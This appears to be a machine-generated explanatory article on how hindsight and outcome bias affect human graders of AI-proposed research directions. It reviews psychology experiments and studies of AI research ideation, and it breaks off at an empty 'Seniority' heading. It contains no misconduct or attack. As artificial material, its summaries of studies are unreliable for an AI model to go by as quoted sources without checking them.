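# Hindsight bias when humans grade AI-generated research directions

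## What is being graded, and what the grader knows

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable or more likely after learning it than one would have before. It affects people grading research directions proposed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they already know, or can guess, which directions later succeeded. A research direction is a problem and a proposed approach to it, stated before the results exist. The grader is the person who scores or ranks these proposals. The outcome is whatever later happened to the direction, including whether anyone tried it, whether it worked, and whether other researchers cited it. Outcome bias is a related error in which a grader rates a proposal higher or lower because of how it turned out, by more than the result warrants as evidence.

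### Why AI proposals need grading

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now produce research proposals cheaply and in bulk. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports generation costs of roughly 3 to 19 US cents per idea, excluding failed attempts and the cost of mapping the literature beforehand. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a model wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left about 5% of them, or some 200 per topic.

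Testing research ideas is expensive. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each turned one idea into a finished project, spending 103 hours on average. At the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus, pay was about $2,660 per idea, before computing costs. At that rate, testing 200 ideas on a single topic would cost more than half a million dollars. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) argues that ideas must be filtered before testing because running hundreds of experiments is infeasible. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a market that would price AI-generated proposals before anyone carries them out.

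AI agents are making small tests cheaper. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had agents propose 415 inexpensive pilot experiments on language models and gave a second agent at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor to run each. All but three finished. But such a pilot only indicates whether a direction deserves a larger study, and someone still has to decide which larger studies to fund.

AI companies want models to make more of those decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions. For now, people at OpenAI still judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also lists choosing problems among the remaining human advantages, and says that new ideas and initiatives inside the company have multiplied far beyond what its staff can follow up.

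How well models choose seems to depend on how much of the problem someone has already fixed for them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that, on eight set research problems, the best model needed less than half the experimental computing that an expert needed to reach the same score. Kanke's agents had to pick their own experiments from a recent paper, and an agent's top choice did no better, as far as the data could show, than the experiment it had written down first. To find out whether models are improving at this more open kind of choice, someone has to grade the directions they propose.

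### Before the test, after it, and years later

The simplest arrangement is to grade a proposal before anyone has tested it. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews of proposals that all followed one template, from a problem statement through a step-by-step experiment plan to a fallback plan. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall. They had the text, their knowledge of the field and their opinions about what tends to work, but no results existed yet. The team also had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers could not easily tell AI ideas from human ones. This is an example of blinding, which means preventing the grader from knowing a given fact.

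Graders who don't know how a proposal turned out can't be biased by its result, but they often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals. Before the researchers had talked to one another, two of them agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A grader who feels this unsure has good reason to rely on a known result when one is available.

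A grader may not know the answer to a research question even if it was published long ago. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared proposals from 19 models with condensed versions of papers by the political economist James Snyder, many of them decades old. The answers to Snyder's questions had already been published, so Hall and Myers picked human graders who were not very familiar with his work and asked them which proposal would teach more if nobody already knew the answers. This put the graders in roughly the same position as reviewers judging a proposal before it is tested.

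Once somebody has tried the idea, the grader has results to read. The 58 reviewers in the 2025 study by Si and colleagues received a short paper and the code for each project, again without learning whether a person or a model had supplied the idea. The study showed them the results by design, but this changed what they were grading. An "effectiveness" score in the earlier reviews was a guess about how an experiment would turn out, whereas in the later ones it was based on that experiment's results. The reviewers also knew only how one researcher's attempt had gone within a three-month window, so they could not say whether a second team would have done better with the same idea.

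Anthropic ran a test in which the grader's knowledge was more lopsided. Its staff collected 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had taken a step that sent the session off course. Various models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A language model acting as grader, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's or the model's step was better. The grader knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had run the model's step. The best model won 64% of the comparisons. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and it cautions that the figure is not a like-for-like comparison. The choice of moments evidently matters a great deal, because the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next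 move was already strong. A grader that has seen the ending could also reward a suggestion merely for resembling what eventually worked.

In backtesting, a model generates proposals from literature up to a past cutoff date, and evaluators score them against what was published afterwards. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and looked for matching papers from the following 30 months. A program scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its best match, and gave zero to any idea without a match. Jiang warns that a zero does not make an idea bad, since researchers may not have pursued it within the window. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of comparison for more than 90,000 proposals, which were written from literature frozen at 2025 and compared with papers published in 2026.

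Anyone who grades from the published record knows which directions people pursued and which of those drew attention. The record contains almost nothing about directions that nobody pursued. Human graders who have followed the field remember much of this record, so they can use it when grading without being asked to and without looking anything up.

### Quality at proposal time and outcome

Quality at proposal time is how good a direction was given only what could be known when it was proposed. It depends on how likely the work was to succeed, how valuable success would be and what resources the attempt would need, all judged from that information. Decision analysis, a field that developed in the 1960s to study choices under uncertainty, also separates the quality of a decision from its result. A good decision can have a bad result and still have been a good decision.

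Suppose a project takes an investment of one unit and returns ten if it works. If it has a 20% chance of working, it returns two units on average, so it is a good bet even though it fails four times in five. A project with a 5% chance is a bad bet because it returns only half a unit on average, though one in twenty such projects still succeeds. The table shows 100 imaginary projects of each kind.

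| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Good bet** (20% chance of paying back ten times its cost) | 20 projects: a sound choice that paid off | 80 projects: a sound choice with bad luck |
| **Bad bet** (5% chance of paying back ten times its cost) | 5 projects: a poor choice with good luck | 95 projects: a poor choice that went as expected |

Most of the good bets fail. A grader who marks down every failure will mark down 80 good bets along with 95 bad ones, and a grader who praises every success will praise five bad bets. An untaken path, meaning a direction that was open at the time but that nobody pursued, has a row in this table but no column, because it was a good or bad bet whose outcome is unknown.

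For an AI proposer, "what could be known" is usually defined by a cutoff date. The proposal may not use literature published after that date, but everything published by then counts as knowable, including papers that hardly anyone had read. Graders still have to estimate how good the proposal was given what could be known then, and careful graders differ. Outcomes are much easier to observe, so it is tempting to judge quality by them instead.

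### An invented example: attention and memory in 2016

The following case is invented, but the history around it is real. An AI with access only to literature up to the end of 2016 proposes two research directions. Direction A is a translation model built from attention alone. Direction B is a model built around an external memory that the network learns to write to and read from. A grader who scores both proposals in 2026 knows that A became the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models.

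The ideas A builds on had been published by the cutoff date. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) identifies two major foundations of the 2017 transformer paper: a 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network, and a 2014 paper that first proposed attention. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and computes its state at each word from its state at the previous word. Attention lets a translation model learn where in the source sentence to focus (*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, 2026). Researchers at first used attention together with recurrent networks, but the 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, used attention without recurrence.

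A careful grader at the end of 2016 could have found reasons for and against replacing recurrence with attention. A recurrent network has to work through its states in order, which wastes hardware that can do many calculations at once. Attention avoids this problem, but it compares every position in the text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. A model without recurrence also needs some other way to represent word order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out these trade-offs but introduces the decisive step as "a simple question" that several smart people asked, which was whether the recurrent network was needed at all. That is a reasonable way to teach the transformer, but the step also tends to look simple once everyone knows the answer.

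Knowing the answer could alter four of the 2026 grader's judgements. The grader could rate A as more promising, having seen it succeed. They might also rate A as less original because every student now learns its design, or as more original because the transformer became famous. They could rate B as less promising, although they have seen no test of that particular proposal. And they could come to believe that anyone in 2016 would have seen that A was more promising than B. An AI that had ranked B above A would then look like a poor judge of research because of one result that nobody could have seen at the time.

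Some change in these ratings may be legitimate, because success is some evidence that a proposal was good. The bias is any change beyond what that evidence supports. The example also assumes that the AI was trained on nothing from after 2016. A model trained on later text might simply have remembered the transformer. Knowledge from after the cutoff date is called leakage when it reaches the generator, the proposal text or the grader. In this example, it reaches only the grader.

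### Effect size, agreement and study design

The standardised effect size d is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. In the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, finished projects that began as human ideas had an average overall score of 4.00, compared with 3.41 for those that began as AI ideas. The standard deviations were 1.59 and 1.46, which gives a d of about 0.39. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

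Kappa measures inter-rater agreement, or how often graders give the same verdict, corrected for chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a clear and confident preference, and estimated that other researchers would share that preference 77% of the time. Chance agreement between two options is 50%, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54. The best model they tested matched the preferred choice 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.20.

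In a within-person design, the same graders judge with and without knowing the outcome, while in a between-person design, one group knows the outcome and another does not. The first controls for how strict each grader is, but graders may remember their first answer and try to stay consistent with it. The second avoids that problem but needs more graders. The two studies by Si and colleagues mix the designs, since two separately recruited groups of reviewers scored the same ideas, one before execution and the other after.

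## Hindsight bias: results look foreseeable once they are known

Someone who learns how a piece of research turned out can misremember their own prediction, come to think that the result was bound to happen, or believe that they saw it coming. Psychologists call these the memory, inevitability and foreseeability components of hindsight bias. Groß and Bayen (2021) explain in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* that the components can occur separately or together. Because inevitability is a judgement about the world and foreseeability is a judgement about somebody's thinking, a grader could believe without contradiction that the transformer was bound to work and that nobody in 2016 could have known it.

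Researchers measure hindsight bias with two standard designs. In the hypothetical design, one group estimates the chance of each possible outcome without knowing the result. Another group learns the result and answers as if it had not. The bias is the difference between the two groups' estimates for the outcome that happened. In the memory design, the same people make a forecast, learn the result and then try to recall their forecast. The bias is how far the recalled forecast moves from the original towards the result. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) combined both designs in one study.

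People who grade an old AI proposal are usually like the informed group in the hypothetical design. They never made a forecast about it, so they have to imagine the one they would have made. The memory design more closely matches a researcher who had an opinion about attention in 2016 and now tries to remember it.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper that began this line of research. Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One event was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage contained reasons to expect either side to do well. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew how to fight in the mountains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

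One group read only this passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence added that named one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome, in percentages adding up to 100, and rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been. The table shows the average estimates from the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

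| Outcome of the war | Estimate when not told the outcome | Estimate when told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Being told an outcome raised students' estimates of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether the report was true or false. Fischhoff named this effect "creeping determinism". Only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

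The change can also be written in odds, the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of anything else. For a British victory, the odds rose from 33.8/66.2 = 0.51 to 57.2/42.8 = 1.34, a factor of 2.6. The average factor across the 24 outcomes was 1.96, and the factor tended to be larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. On a seven-point scale, Hebrew-speaking students who knew no outcome rated the relevance of the British officers' hard-won caution at 4.28. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A research proposal also contains facts that support different predictions, so a grader who knows the result may weigh them differently from one who doesn't.

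Learning an outcome can justify a higher estimate of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two draws of each colour, a blue fifth draw is a good reason to think that blue had been more likely than 50%. Fischhoff therefore ran the experiment again with 80 students who all received an outcome but had to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". With that instruction, the right answer is whatever uninformed students would say. The informed students still overshot by 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than the 10.8 points when students were not asked to ignore the outcome.

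The average overshoot was uneven, though, at about 12 points for the riot and the two therapy cases but only about 1 point for the Gurkha war. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result except sampling error.

Another 94 students guessed how students who had not known the outcome had answered. For 14 of the 16 reported outcomes, those who knew the outcome guessed higher than those who didn't, and the average difference was 8.7 points. People who know an outcome attribute their own hindsight to others. A grader does much the same when deciding whether any competent researcher would have seen that a direction was promising.

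Fischhoff and Beyth's study used the memory design. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. For events that they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly recalled higher numbers than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events that they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly recalled lower numbers, which could have been chance.

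According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would typically remember giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if they thought it had not. Only about half of the original students were in class for the second questionnaire, so the researchers had to reach the others by post.

### When the outcome is a research result

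Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, used scientific experiments as their material, so their work is closer to the grading of research. They were interested in observers who call a study's result predictable and conclude that the study was unnecessary. In one of their scenarios, researchers inject a female rat with blood from a mother rat and watch whether she behaves like a mother. As Groß and Bayen recount, participants who had learned an alleged result thought it more likely than participants who had not, and more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. The informed participants also found the results less surprising.

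The estimates about repeating the experiment are harder to interpret than Fischhoff's earlier results. One rat that behaves like a mother is some evidence that the next one will too, so part of the increase in the estimates is reasonable.

Salmen and colleagues reused the four 1977 scenarios with 90 people, recruited from psychology courses in Heidelberg, and asked them to answer as if they did not know the result. In one scenario, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and it then strengthens or weakens. Averaged over the four scenarios, participants gave the actual result a 49.8% chance when they didn't know it and 58.9% when they did, a d of 0.36. When people answered first without the result and then with it, their average rose from 49.8% to 62.8%, a d of 0.52. The experimenters had explained hindsight bias to all of them beforehand.

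*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) found much less hindsight bias using real findings from psychology. In the study, 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students read short accounts of four published studies, including one on early television exposure and language delay. Some participants learned the results, some also received an explanation, and others had to treat the results only as possibilities. Among the online workers, those who didn't know the results were the most surprised by all four, but the difference was clearly significant for only one. The groups' estimates of whether a result would replicate differed significantly for none of the four studies among the workers and for one among the students.

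The procedure may have hidden the bias. Before giving their ratings, all participants had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this corrected the bias in the informed groups. The uninformed group had also just written why the actual result might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them too.

### The replication record

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failed ones. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports the successful one, a very close replication of the experiment that asks people to ignore what they know. It had 890 participants and found an average effect size of d = 0.60. The same team also replicated the main 1977 experiment on scientific results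 with 608 participants, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the average d as 0.40.

In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed estimates. Pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12, with a printed 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The lower limit may be a misprint, because an interval around 0.12 that ends at 0.37 would normally start at about −0.13. With that correction, the interval would include zero.

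The other failed replication is Pinto (2024), which also combined the replication with questions about depressive symptoms. The sentence the atlas quotes from Pinto is nearly identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues, so the two works may describe the same data. If they do, there has been one failure rather than two.

Sample size alone probably doesn't explain why the results differ. If each team divided its participants evenly among five groups, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, Chen and colleagues had 178 people per group and the Brazilian team had 86. With 86 people per group, a single comparison would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 98% of the time, but an effect of 0.12 only about 12% of the time. The Brazilian study would then have been large enough to find an effect like the one Chen and colleagues found, but too small to rule out a slight one.

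The materials may have contributed. Fischhoff chose events that students knew just well enough to make sensible guesses about, but Brazilian readers today may not know enough to do that for the colonial Gurkha war in Nepal or a 1967 near-riot in the United States. The original experiment also found almost no bias for the Gurkha war, so the effect seems to vary by event even among similar students.

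These few repeats are a small part of the evidence. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 150 articles and chapters and two meta-analyses, with findings from fields including medical diagnosis, politics and finance. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the bias as present in many experimental and real-world settings. It is reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in people who grade research, but no single number from these studies can be used to correct their scores.

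Even a moderate effect could matter for such grading. The d of 0.40 for scientific results is about as large as the gap of 0.39 that Si and colleagues found between finished projects based on human ideas and those based on AI ideas. If graders knew the outcomes for only one of the two sets of proposals, a bias of that size could create or hide such a difference.

### When the three components move apart

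Learning an outcome does not always make it seem more foreseeable. Groß and Bayen had 46 younger and 45 older adults listen to 16 everyday scenarios, on subjects such as health, travel and family, and imagine themselves in them. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well they knew what would happen, how settled the ending already was, and whether they expected it to be good or bad. They then heard the scenarios again with a good or bad ending, and answered the same questions about how things had looked before they knew the ending.

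Participants' ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and their ratings of inevitability by 8.5, the opposite of the usual bias. Yet their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the actual ending. Older adults' memories shifted more than younger adults', but the two age groups did not differ on the other two measures.

Groß and Bayen think participants found the endings hard to explain because the scenarios gave no reasons for them. Some of the fall may also have been justified. Participants had mostly expected good endings, but half of the endings were bad, so many participants were less able to predict the endings than they had thought.

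Researchers who only asked graders whether a result was foreseeable could therefore miss the bias, because graders might find a strange result as surprising as ever and still remember favouring the idea more than they did.

### Mechanisms, and what they predict for experts

According to Blank and colleagues, no single theory explains all of these findings, and several processes probably contribute. Most of the experiments above used students or members of the public, so how far their results apply to experts depends partly on which processes cause the bias.

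One possible cause of hindsight bias is ordinary learning. People who learn a fact also revise their beliefs about related things, and can then use only the revised beliefs to reconstruct an earlier guess. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people learned the true values of some objects and then misremembered their estimates for other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved. If this explanation is right, the graders who know a field best would have the most later knowledge to set aside. A specialist in machine translation has learned from ten years of papers that attention works, so hiding the one paper that matches a proposal would not restore what that person believed in 2016.

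People also try to make sense of what happened. Fischhoff suggested that they fit the outcome and the earlier facts into one coherent story. Alternatively, he proposed, they may reason backwards from the outcome to what came before. This can hide the ways things might have gone differently, much as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turns. Groß and Bayen note that outcomes seem more inevitable when a good explanation is available. Experts can think of more explanations than students can. If this sense-making matters most, experts should be especially prone to see a success as inevitable when researchers in the field understand why it happened.

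People may also start from the outcome and adjust away from it. Someone who knows that a direction worked may start near 100% and look for reasons to lower the estimate, but such adjustments are usually too small. People who have forgotten their original estimate can make a similar error when they reconstruct it knowing the answer. That would fit the larger errors after longer delays in the Nixon study. If so, experts who remember their earlier forecasts well should distort them less than those who only vaguely remember what they thought in 2016.

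Two leading models of the bias assume that learning the outcome changes the stored memory. Salmen and colleagues tested whether people can undo this. Some participants first answered with the result in front of them, then saw the same scenario without it and were asked not to use what they had just learned. Their average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, about the same as the uninformed estimates. Two weeks later, people's answers still resembled their last ones.

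Salmen and colleagues conclude that people respond partly to what they think a question is asking for, and that displaying the result in the question suggests they should use it in their answer. If so, a grading form that printed citation counts next to each proposal could increase the bias even among experts who already knew which proposals had succeeded. But each scenario had only two possible outcomes, so the average near 50% could also have come from people defaulting to "fifty-fifty" rather than recovering the view they would have had without the result.

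Motives can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. Claiming to have known all along is flattering, while claiming not to have seen a bad result coming can protect people from blame if it was partly under their control. An expert who supported a successful direction early might exaggerate how foreseeable its success was, and one who rejected it might insist that nobody could have known. According to Groß and Bayen, the evidence that people adjust their hindsight to protect their feelings is mixed and inconclusive. In their own study, the emotions participants reported were mostly unrelated to the bias.

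There is less direct evidence about whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment, psychology students who had studied statistics for at least a year showed much the same pattern as students who had not. That suggests general training in statistics is not enough, but it is weak evidence about specialists who judge work in their own field. Blank and colleagues list expertise among the individual differences that researchers have studied, and describe research on these differences as lacking overall. Experts probably cannot rely on being careful, since Fischhoff concludes in his retrospective that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

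### Which ratings of proposal A should change

In the example from 2016, a grader in 2026 knows that proposal A, the translation model built from attention alone, succeeded. Suppose the grader has to rate how likely A was to work, judging from what people knew in 2016. This task is the closest to those in the experiments, which suggest that knowing the outcome will raise the rating even if the grader is told to ignore it. Most of that increase would be an error, because the rating should reflect the case for A as it stood in 2016, though A's success may be slight evidence of how strong that case was.

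Errors of this kind can make a bad bet look like a good one. The project in the earlier example was a bad bet because it had only a 5% chance of paying back ten times its cost. If it succeeds and the grader's odds rise by Fischhoff's average factor of 1.96, its chance of success will seem to have been about 9%, and it will look like a nearly break-even bet. If the odds rise by a factor of 3.5, the largest in the 1975 data, the chance will seem to have been about 16%, and the project will look clearly worthwhile. This calculation is only an illustration, because the factors come from students judging unfamiliar events, but the factor did tend to be largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

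Other ratings should change, because the grader has learned something about the world since 2016. If the form asks whether a team that built A today would get a working translation model, the grader should now be nearly certain that it would, since the success is direct evidence about the method. The grader should also be more confident that a translation model can work without recurrence.

A's originality should stay the same, since it depends on how A compared with what had been published by the end of 2016. The weight of the arguments for and against A should also stay the same. The amount of computation needed to compare every position in a text with every other was a real objection in 2016, and a grader who now thinks it is trivial may be making the same error as the students who reassessed the British officers' caution.

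Proposal B, the model with an external memory, should not lose points because A succeeded. In Fischhoff's task the four percentages had to add up to 100, so a higher estimate for one outcome meant lower estimates for the others. But two research directions can both work or both fail, so A's success doesn't show whether B would have worked.

Finally, the form might ask whether researchers in 2016 expected A to succeed. That is a historical question, and what those researchers wrote at the time is better evidence than a grader's impression of what they thought. Fischhoff's students were confident enough to answer a similar question about their peers, but those who knew the outcome mostly credited those peers with foresight they had not had.

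## Outcome bias: the same choice is rated higher when it succeeds

Outcome bias distorts a grader's view of how good a choice was, rather than how likely its result was, which is hindsight bias. Either bias can occur without the other.

Suppose the good bet from the earlier example, with its 20% chance of paying back ten times its cost, fails. One grader still puts the original chance at 20% and agrees the project was a good bet, but cuts its score from 7 to 5 because it failed. This grader shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. Another grader shows hindsight bias, now believing the chance was only 12% from the start. This grader still recommends funding the project, because at 12% it would have returned 1.2 times its cost on average. If the estimate had fallen below 10%, the project would have looked like a loss, and the recommendation would have changed too.

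An outcome can therefore affect a rating directly, or indirectly by changing the estimated odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, set out to measure only the direct effect. They told participants the odds and everything else the decision-maker had known, so the outcome gave participants no further information about the quality of the choice.

### An operation with an 8% death rate

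In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania judged 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that both choices were equally good. The instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind each decision.

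On average, raters gave the physician's decision 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap between success and failure was 0.70.

Each student rated both versions of every pair, spaced well apart in the questionnaire. In 46% of the comparisons, the student gave both versions the same rating, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When the ratings differed, students rated the successful version higher almost five times as often as the failed one.

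Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still showed the bias, including four who said they had not taken the outcome into account.

### One history per grader

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants after registering their main hypotheses and analyses. Each participant read only one version of the story and rated the decision on the same scale from −3 to 3.

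| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

On the 1988 scale, participants rated the physician's decision nearly "correct, all things considered" when the operation succeeded, but about halfway between "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" and a toss-up when it failed. The case for operating was the same in both versions.

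The between-person design is closer to how people grade research. Someone who grades the attention-only translation model in 2026 knows that it succeeded. They don't also grade a version of the proposal that failed, so they have no earlier answer to stay consistent with and nothing to alert them that the outcome is affecting their score. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments on negligence and blame with 2,043 participants. They also found that the outcome had a much larger effect when people saw only one outcome than when they could compare two.

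The replication's procedure may also have enlarged the effect. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have suggested that the outcome mattered. They also tested only one scenario. Because they had no group that didn't learn the outcome, they couldn't measure how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

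The 44 people who said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count still gave higher average ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a d of 0.64. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08, because the group was so small.

Most of the other participants thought outcomes should count, nearly the reverse of what the eight students said in 1988. They answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. Others may have been applying a different standard from the researchers'. Graders asked to rate "the quality of this proposal" could also apply a different standard, because the phrase could refer to the proposal as it stood or to everything that came of it.

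### Rejected options and later trust

Ratings of a choice also depend on how the rejected option would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated choices between simple gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, after being told that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance outcome. In one case, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. Students rated this choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option moved ratings by about 5 points, roughly half as much as the result of the chosen one.

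Graders could make the same error by marking down an AI that in 2016 ranked the external-memory model above the attention-only model.

Outcomes also affected whether people trusted the decision-maker with the next choice. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a decision-making class to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the evenly split one.

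This switch was right only if the first card was black. A red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards than black, so the classmate should have stayed with it after drawing one. The classmate who won both times had therefore made the worse decision. Yet among students who saw the classmate win, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide again and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw the classmate lose, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

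A laboratory could make the same mistake if it decides whether to rely on a model's next proposals by looking only at how the last few turned out.

### Experts who grade reasoning

The participants in these experiments were students and online workers. Supervisors of trainee doctors are closer to research graders because judging other people's reasoning is part of their job. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 such supervisors in the Netherlands six written cases. In one, a trainee sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. The case had two versions, identical until the final paragraph, in which the patient either recovers or gets worse because there was a clot.

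Each supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly, and never saw both versions of the same case. They gave the trainee's reasoning 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the same reasoning could pass or fail depending on whether the patient recovered.

The supervisors' comments would not have exposed the bias, because they read as specific criticisms of the trainee's reasoning. Supervisors made 31% more negative points after a bad ending, but about 97% of all their points were about the diagnostic process and hardly any mentioned the result. Writing the comments did not reduce the bias either, since supervisors who then scored the trainee again gave almost the same marks. Graders of research proposals who are asked to justify their scores might likewise raise reasonable-sounding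 objections that they would not have raised if the project had worked.

The supervisors did not know the odds of each diagnosis, and van Sassen and colleagues did not ask them to estimate the odds. Some of the one-point gap could therefore come from hindsight bias, because supervisors who knew about the clot may have thought it was more likely from the start.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency doctors. For each case, physicians were randomly told of a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. They judged whether the care had been adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The table gives the results for three of the four cases, along with how the researchers had classified the quality of care beforehand.

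| Case (quality of care) | Called the care adequate: good / no / bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: good / no / bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% / 31% / 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

The group that learned no outcome provides a baseline, which the bypass studies lacked. When the care was good, a bad outcome nearly halved the share of physicians who rated it adequate, while a good outcome hardly changed that share. When the care was poor, a good outcome tripled the share and a bad one made little difference. This is partly because a share of 84% has little room to rise and a share of 8% has little room to fall. The same limits would apply to ratings of research proposals, so bad luck would most affect the ratings of sound proposals and good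 luck would most affect those of weak ones.

In the fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care. Neither the ratings nor the estimated chances differed significantly between the groups. Knowing the outcome seems to matter less when the quality of a decision is obvious.

### Seniority

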